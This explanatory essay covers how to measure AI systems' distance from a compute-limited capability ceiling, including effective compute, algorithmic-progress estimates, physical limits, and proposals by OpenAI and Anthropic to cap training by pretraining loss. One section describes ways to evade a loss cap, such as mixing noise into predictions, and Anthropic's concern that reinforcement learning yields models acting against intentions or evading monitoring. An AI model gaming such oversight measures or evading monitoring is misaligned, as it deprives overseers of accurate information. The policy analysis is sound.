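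The amount of compute operating worldwide is uncertain because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the operating total.

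Whether a system passes the compute part of the definition can depend on which compute counts as available. Suppose a system scores 80 on one chip, where no program could score more than 82. If only that chip counts, the system is 2 points below the limit. If all of its developer's chips count, the limit might be 95, and the same system would be 15 points below it.

Counting only the compute that a system actually uses lets developers choose their own standard, because giving the system less hardware lowers the limit. This still seems the most natural choice, since no single system can draw on all the world's chips.

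### Effective compute

Developers get more out of AI partly by using more chips and partly by using them better. Effective compute combines the two. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as

effective compute = training compute × gain in compute efficiency

If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a training run of 10^25 operations using it is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^25 operations using the old method.

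Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the total could be much larger or smaller.

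Newer figures confirm the hardware factor. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates it at 1.49 per year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar changed little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The spending factor depends on whose spending one measures. According to Epoch AI's trends page, last updated in November 2026, the cost of training frontier language models rises 3.5-fold per year. Multiplied by 1.49, that gives 5.2, close to the page's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If that growth continues until 2030, training runs will use about 3,000 times more compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The combined computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 per year, including the improvement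 in the chips.

With algorithms improving threefold per year, effective compute grows about 15-fold per year for the largest training runs and 7.5-fold for the world's new chips. Genewein and colleagues use a round figure of 10-fold, which is between the two.

Even the growth rate of physical compute depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Counting operations does not capture some of what makes new hardware useful, such as faster memory.

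The main problem with using effective compute for the compute part of the definition is that it multiplies the amount of hardware by the efficiency of algorithms, which affect the gap differently. More chips raise the limit, B(C), while better algorithms raise the system's own score, V(p), without changing B(C), which already assumes the best possible program. A tenfold rise in effective compute could therefore leave a system closer to its limit or further from it.

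### Why a stronger system can be further from its limit

A weak system, such as the pocket calculator discussed earlier, can be at the limit of its compute while a far stronger one wastes most of a data centre's compute. Meeting the compute part of the definition alone therefore doesn't show how capable a system is.

More hardware can also widen the gap. A system that scores 70 where the limit is 75 has a gap of 5 points. With ten times the compute, its score might rise to 74 while the limit rises to 92, so the gap would grow to 18 points even though the system had improved.

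A program that makes poor use of extra compute could easily fall further from its limit as its compute grows. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, even when given more compute. Progress in chess came mostly from better search methods, such as learning to judge which moves deserve attention. If an owner adds chips without improving the search, the best possible program may gain much more from them than the existing one does.

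On easy tasks, the gap can narrow instead, because extra hardware can't raise B(C) once it reaches 100%, while the system's score can still improve.

### What better algorithms reveal about older systems

If the compute needed for a fixed result falls threefold every year, today's developers can match a four-year-old system with 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times less compute. The old system therefore used at least 81 times as much compute as necessary, and possibly far more, because today's method may be wasteful too.

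This argument depends on a reliable rate of progress and on where that progress came from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contributions of data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

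The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold per year. The experiment shows that the 2019 method used at least 3.7 times as much compute as necessary if its developers were limited to the text of 2019, or 44 times as much if they could have used any text.

Patel and Han's budget was also about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Many design improvements made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments don't measure.

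Other estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6× when the data and model size are fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress, including later stages of training, is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

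| Estimate | Gain per year | Minimum waste of a four-year-old system |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 7 times |
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 13 times |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3 | 81 times |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10,000 times |
| MIRI | 60 | 13 million times |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that they also rely on little data, since companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the interval for one family of models runs from 1, meaning no gain, to 10. Most of these estimates use data from before the unusually fast fall in pretraining loss in 2026, so they may be out of date.

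The same improvement can also reduce the compute needed by a larger factor at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM that used 10^15 operations, and 26 times less to match one that used 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, but the largest experiments used only about 10^18.

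By that extrapolation, 88% of the gains at 2023 compute budgets came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from applying these two ideas with ever more compute. The extrapolation also means that a method can waste little compute on a small budget and an enormous amount on a large one, so a gap measured in small experiments doesn't necessarily apply to a frontier model.

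Some savings also leave out compute that somebody else spent. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT first, so the total was 103% of BERT's training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of a widely quoted threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models. The inference that an old system used 81 times too much compute is sound only if the newer method doesn't depend on work done after the old system was built.

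Even a perfect estimate of past progress would put no upper bound on the gap between today's AI systems and the limit set by available compute, because a much better method may exist that nobody has found. Extrapolating the trend may forecast future improvements well, but it doesn't establish how many remain.

### Forethought's estimate of the room that remains

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to estimate the remaining room for AI progress directly. They describe the article, from the research organisation Forethought, as a rough research note, and they set aside human obstacles such as regulation.

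| Source of growth | Room for improvement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10^13 | Comparison with the human brain, plus guesses |
| Chip technology | About 10^6 | Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10^5 | More electricity for AI, then far more solar power |
| Chip production in space | A further 10^9 | All the energy the sun emits |

The note's software estimate assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. It puts training for OpenAI's GPT-6 at 10^29 operations, 10^5 times as many, by assuming that training compute grows by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

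Davidson and colleagues then argue that the brain isn't the most efficient learner possible. People spend little of their lives on focused study, they have to communicate through language, and their brains are subject to biological constraints. Evolution is also a blind search, unlikely to have found the best design. The note estimates that removing these handicaps would save another factor of 10^4 to 10^12, for a total of 10^9 to 10^17. Software would take about 27 years to improve by 10^13, the middle of that range, at a threefold gain per year, or 13 years at a tenfold gain.

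The comparison between GPT-6 and a person has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that each of GPT-6's computations is as useful as one of the brain's, but then the extra compute would produce extra ability and would not be wasted. Getting a factor of 100,000 requires assuming that GPT-6 ends up only about as capable as one person, although language models already know far more facts than anyone does. Second, the 10^29 figure was a projection. Replacing it with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 reduces the factor from 100,000 to 500.

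The figure for the brain is uncertain too, because neurons don't perform floating-point operations and any conversion requires a theory of which details of their activity matter. The 10^24 operations also cover only one lifetime, so they leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby starts with, just as a count of the compute used to run an AI system leaves out its training.

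The most speculative part is how much efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level. In the discussion of a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says that he asked various people this question and had others review the results. He accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range he used, so the factor of 10^13 is a considered guess that could be too high or too low.

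For hardware, the note cites an estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and it bases the rest of its hardware estimate on physics. For production, it estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the total energy supply by about 3,000. Multiplying these two factors gives 300,000, or roughly 10^5.

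Adding up the exponents gives growth in effective compute by a factor of 10^24 on Earth, or 10^33 with all the sun's energy. Only the factor of 10^13 from software measures how far today's programs are from their limit. The rest is how much people could raise that limit by building more and better chips.

### Comparing a data centre with brains

If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, a brain performs roughly 10^15 per second, which is about half an H100's peak. Colossus 2 would then have the raw compute of about 3 million brains.

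Genewein and colleagues' human baseline for ASI was tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 20,000 experts would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in that time, and Colossus 2 could perform as many in about 24 days. The definition requires B(C) to be at least h + m, where h is the experts' score, and the comparison is some reason to think that existing hardware has enough compute to match h. But if the brain estimate is a hundred times too low, Colossus 2 would need more than six years, and an ASI is supposed to need no more than about one.

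The calculation also suggests a large software gap, since no AI system running on Colossus 2 performs like a well-organised institute of 3 million people. The calculation is weaker evidence of that gap than a better program would be, because nobody can run a brain's algorithms on a chip and check the result.

Brains and chips can also be compared by speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second. Even if it took 1,000 consecutive transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of thought in under an hour.

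A machine that has the same thoughts as a person, only sooner, would do much better on tasks with deadlines, but it may need just as many operations to reach those thoughts. On a task without a deadline it would score no higher than the person, and we couldn't infer from its speed how close it was to B(C).

### Landauer's and Bremermann's limits

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is always in the same one. The lost disorder has to go somewhere, so the computer releases heat:

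energy per erased bit ≥ k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Davidson and colleagues assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, because it takes in two numbers and returns one, and the intermediate steps erase a few more bits. That allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The best chips at the time performed about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement.

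This isn't an absolute limit on computing, because the minimum falls with temperature and a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could avoid most erasures. Nobody has built a practical reversible computer on a large scale.

Hans Bremermann calculated a limit on computing speed from the energy contained in matter. A computer of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is about 10^50 bits per second, while an H100 GPU performs about 10^15 operations per second.

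Both limits restrict C, the number of operations a machine can perform, but neither gives the highest score a program could reach with that many operations. To work out from them whether a machine can do a task, we also need to know how many operations the task requires. For example, suppose the only way to break a cipher is to try every key, and each try takes one operation. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could try every 256-bit key in under three minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take it about 10^72 years.

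Nobody has a similar count for curing ageing or restoring the climate of 1800. Genewein and colleagues, who list both limits among the constraints on any ASI, say it's hard to tell from such constraints whether abilities like these are possible. A cure for ageing might take 10^25 operations to find with the right method and 10^60 with the wrong one. Landauer's limit would rule out the longer search on any realistic supply of energy, but we can't tell from it whether the better method exists.

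## Prediction loss as a yardstick

Developers can measure a language model's progress by showing it text it hasn't seen and recording how much probability it gives to each actual next token. They don't need to choose a list of tasks or have anyone mark the answers. The result, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, has a minimum that no predictor can beat in the long run, but nobody knows that minimum for ordinary text.

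### From probabilities to compressed files

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model has read "I" and predicts the rest one word at a time, with these made-up probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Loss, −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| really | 5% | 3.00 |
| like | 40% | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |
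| Average | | 2.61 |

The log-perplexity is the average, 2.61. The perplexity is e^2.61, or about 14, which means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 14 equally likely words. A log-perplexity of 0 would mean the model gave every correct word a probability of 100%.

A sender and a receiver who both have the model can use the same probabilities to compress the sentence. They divide the line from 0 to 1 so that every possible continuation gets a segment as long as its probability. The segment for "really like chocolate" is 0.0004 long, which is the product of the probabilities. The sender names a point inside it, which takes about 11 bits plus one or two for rounding. The total loss is also about 11 bits (11.3) when converted from natural logarithms to base 2.

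In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats prediction and compression as equivalent. He argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text.

Solomonoff's predictor, an idealized form of induction, has a guaranteed limit on its total loss, which counts every error from the first symbol onwards. Developers test a language model only after it has trained on trillions of tokens, so its test loss isn't directly comparable to that total and doesn't reflect how much data or compute the model needed to reach it.

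### The entropy floor

The best possible average loss is the entropy of the source. If μ gives the true probabilities and q is the predictor, then

average loss of q = entropy of μ + the cost of the errors in q's probabilities

A predictor's expected log loss is never lower than the entropy of what it predicts. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.325 nats per flip. A predictor that always gives heads an 80% chance loses 0.362 nats per flip on average, which is 0.037 more than the entropy.

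We can calculate this excess because we know the coin's bias. Someone who knew only the predictor's loss could conclude that the entropy was at most about 0.362, but it could be much lower, or even zero if the flips followed a hidden rule.

People have tried to estimate the entropy of English since 1951, when Shannon asked volunteers to guess a text letter by letter and counted their guesses. He put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The true value may be below 0.6, because his derivation of the lower figure assumed an ideal guesser, and a person who guessed better could have brought it down.

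The entropy also depends on what the predictor is allowed to know. A programmer who has read the plan for a piece of software can predict its code better than a stranger can, and one who has a copy of the code can predict it perfectly. Even with that settled, the compute limit may be well above the entropy:

entropy ≤ lowest loss any program can reach with C operations ≤ the model's loss

If the data's entropy were known, subtracting it from the model's loss would give an upper bound on the model's gap to the limit, but that bound would be useless for data like the encrypted gigabyte.

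### The constant in the scaling laws

Developers do have a number that they call the irreducible loss. It comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Google DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla used this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

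E is the value that best fits past training runs, not a direct measurement of the entropy of text. DeepMind's fit gave 1.69. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the study's charts, fitted the same formula and got 1.82. An earlier scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had no such constant, so its predicted loss fell towards zero. It also fitted their experiments well, although they expected the trend to level off eventually.

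E is also the floor for one way of building models, so a better design may reach a loss below it.

Recent figures from the AI company Magic show how unstable these floors are. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the loss on private code of four models, each trained with roughly ten times the compute of the one before:

| Training compute (operations) | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
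| 10^21 | 0.246 |
| 10^22 | 0.222 |
| 10^23 | 0.202 |
| 10^24 | 0.194 |

If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a constant fraction of the previous fall, the loss approaches a floor. The falls between the three smaller runs are 0.024 and 0.020, which give a floor of about 0.10. The falls between the three larger runs are 0.020 and 0.008, which give a floor of about 0.19. Neither is a serious estimate, since the compute gaps between runs are only approximately tenfold, but a single extra run moved the estimated floor from half the current loss to just below it.

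The same data provide firmer evidence about how much compute other developers have wasted. Magic matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, on private code with 48 times less training compute and on worked mathematics problems with 127 times less. If Magic's data were also available to DeepSeek, DeepSeek's training run used at least 48 times as much compute as it needed to reach its result on that code. Magic's count includes training runs but not the research behind its method.

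### What the last sliver of loss may contain

A small gap between a model's loss and the floor may still matter a great deal. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2020 that a model first learns common patterns, such as spelling and grammar, which account for most of the improvement in its loss. The remaining improvement depends on abilities that are harder to learn and needed less often, such as following a long argument or remembering what each character in a story knows.

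Suppose a detective novel of 100,000 tokens names the murderer near the end. A model that gives ten suspects equal probability has a loss of 2.30 on the name, while one that has worked out the answer and gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is 0.00002, so a developer looking at losses rounded to two decimal places would not notice that one model had solved the case.

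Some of the last sliver of loss comes from phone numbers, file names and the habits of particular programmers, so a model can also lower its loss by memorising more of these without reasoning any better. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares prediction loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. The same 0.01 fall in loss may add more ability at one point on the scale than at another.

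### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released loss figures for its base models, the versions that exist after pretraining but before later training. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase and was kept out of the training data. 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese report on Pachocki's post, lists most of the levels below. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct token, e^(−loss).

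| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What happened at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4; written step-by-step reasoning became productive |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | One solution after another to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

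OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before they began to solve any. The middle column shows a total difference of ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and a model that solves such problems, which fits the argument that small differences in loss can matter a lot.

Pachocki extrapolates the 0.68 to 0.70 window from recent progress. He doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. Yudkowsky, whose comment appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Forecasters can extend the loss curve, but they can't tell where on it superintelligence begins.

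In the post, Pachocki also proposes that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross each limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, notes that Pachocki does not specify the threshold or the milestone that would go with it, and that it is an open question who would check compliance.

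### Progress that may have been waiting

The evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The analysis fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's data, which covered 13 models, but left out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, seven times as fast. Starting at 0.76, the loss would reach the upper edge of Pachocki's window in less than five months at the new rate and in almost three years at the old one.

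Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute produces smaller and smaller falls in loss, so it would not by itself explain the bend. One possible explanation is that AI systems have started to speed up the research. Pachocki expects a similar speedup on a larger scale around 2027.

LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements and use the computing power it had built up. gw considers this the explanation that others have to improve on, but doesn't claim it is certainly right.

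The shape of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came almost three years apart. If the loss reached 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, it fell by an average of about 0.04 per year after GPT-4, which is twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of METR's later rate. Data from 2027 should help distinguish the explanations, because a backlog eventually runs out. AI assistance could also have contributed.

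Whatever its cause, the long flat stretch shows that loss can level off before it reaches its floor. By METR's fitted line, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by more than 0.1 in the nine months after the end of 2025, though an observer at the start of that period might reasonably have thought it was approaching the entropy of the company's code.

This still doesn't show how far GPT-5.2 was from its compute limit, because the later models may have used far more compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. Testing the compute part of the definition requires that chart, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

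### Tokenisers and test sets

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before a model reads it, and each developer has its own tokeniser. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The extra tokens lower their loss per token even if they predict the text no better.

Suppose two models have the same total loss of 1,000 on a file of 4,400 bytes. The first model's tokeniser cuts the file into 1,100 tokens, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.91, while the second's cuts it into 1,500, which gives 0.67. By the levels in OpenAI's table, the first model would be at GPT-4's level and the second would be past the range where Pachocki expects new abilities.

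Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing the total loss by the number of bytes gives both models 0.33 bits per byte, and Magic already reports its results this way. Davidmanheim's remaining complaint is about negotiation. If a rule favours one company, its rivals have to explain why it needs correcting.

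The correction may also matter within OpenAI's own curve. The company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't account for the change. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test text is small.

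Choosing a common test text is harder. Outsiders can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI published it, developers could train on it. Even if nobody trains on the test text, differences in training data affect the comparison. Patel and Han decided against comparing their models by loss on a fixed text because the models had trained on different collections, and a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. A fall in loss on code may therefore partly reflect training on more code.

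The best evidence that this problem is manageable comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 such models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three mixtures of text gave similar results. Results varied more between individual datasets, so a common test would need text from many sources.

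### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan worked on the 2020 scaling law and is now the company's chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, gives the values.

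| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Their loss is almost the same as GPT-4o's, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

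Reasoning models also use much more running compute per answer, which the base model's loss doesn't reflect either. A base model could reach the lowest loss its training compute permits and still be far from B(C) on mathematics or planning, because the best program for those tasks would use its operations differently from the best program for predicting text.

Kaplan's figures don't allow a direct comparison between the two companies, because each company measured loss on its own code. oaoage reports his view that only the slopes are comparable. Even the slopes need some care, because a tokeniser that produces a third more tokens makes every per-token loss a quarter smaller and the slope a quarter shallower.

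### What a cap on loss would do

A cap would also be easy to evade. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

A less obvious trick would be to mix a little noise into the predictions. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over every possible token. The loss rises by up to 0.105, so a model with a loss of 0.66 could appear to have a loss of about 0.76. The ranking of the tokens doesn't change, so a model that always picks the most likely token would write the same text as before. An inspector with access to the model could find this trick, but developers might have subtler ones, such as small changes in training that worsen the loss without making the model weaker.

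Davidmanheim accepts that the score is easy to sabotage deliberately, but thinks that most other plausible measures are even easier to game, whether accidentally or deliberately. Having independent inspectors choose fresh text and run the test would remove some opportunities to manipulate the score.

Kaplan also worries that companies under a cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, as well as loss. Pachocki's wording already allows for "other measurements",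 so the two proposals are closer than the headlines suggested.

Ivanov has estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss, those released a year later scored on average 6.9 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points per year over the same period. About 52% of the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued without any improvement in loss. If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap could at most halve their rate of progress. It might slow them less, since they would move researchers and chips to kinds of training that the cap didn't cover.

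Research could also continue. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, repeats Anthropic's point that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might cross several levels at once when the cap was lifted. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument and prefers limits on compute, which the draft treaty on superintelligence also uses.

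### How far above people?

On 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a limit in different terms. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They suggest using Pachocki's measure as the yardstick.

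A limit on how far AI may exceed people needs a human baseline and a unit for the distance above it, and perplexity provides neither. A person's loss on the same text would make a poor baseline because people are bad at predicting text. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked volunteers to predict the next token in web text and found that the volunteers did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By that measure, AI exceeded people years ago, when it could barely do school arithmetic.

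A different baseline would have to link levels of loss to human performance at real work, for example by showing that models at 0.70 match a certain kind of research team. This link would be unreliable because a model's performance depends heavily on what happens after pretraining, as the GPT-4.5 and o3 scores show. A laboratory could still agree to stop at 0.70 as a precaution, but that would be a limit on prediction, and the laboratory could only guess how far its systems would exceed human performance at that level.

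### A contest with a compute limit

The Hutter Prize, a compression contest Marcus Hutter has run since 2006, comes much closer to the compute part of the definition. Entrants must compress one gigabyte of text from the English Wikipedia. Their programs have about 50 hours on a single processor core, with 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics card. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, and each 1% improvement on the record earns about 5,000 euros.

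The prize specifies most of what is needed to define the gap to the limit, including the task, the machine, the running compute and the outside information. It also counts program size, so a lookup table doesn't help, because a table that contains the encyclopedia is as long as the encyclopedia. The only thing it doesn't limit or count is the effort of finding the program.

Counting the model's size as part of the compressed length changes the ranking. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used the Chinchilla model to compress the same gigabyte to about 8% of its length. But the model has 70 billion parameters and takes up about 140 gigabytes, so the model and compressed file together were about 140 times as long as the original file.

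In 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won the Hutter Prize with a total of 110,793,128 bytes, or about 0.89 bits per character. The previous record was 112,578,322 bytes, so it was at least 1.78 million bytes above the limit. Nobody knows how far above the limit Orav and Knoll's result is.

Fabrice Bellard's program NNCP compresses the same file to about 107 million bytes, but it runs a neural network on a graphics card and exceeds the contest's limits. Saving those last few million bytes may require more compute than the prize allows, or there may be a way to do it within 50 hours on one core that nobody has programmed. The winning program can't answer questions about the encyclopedia it compresses.
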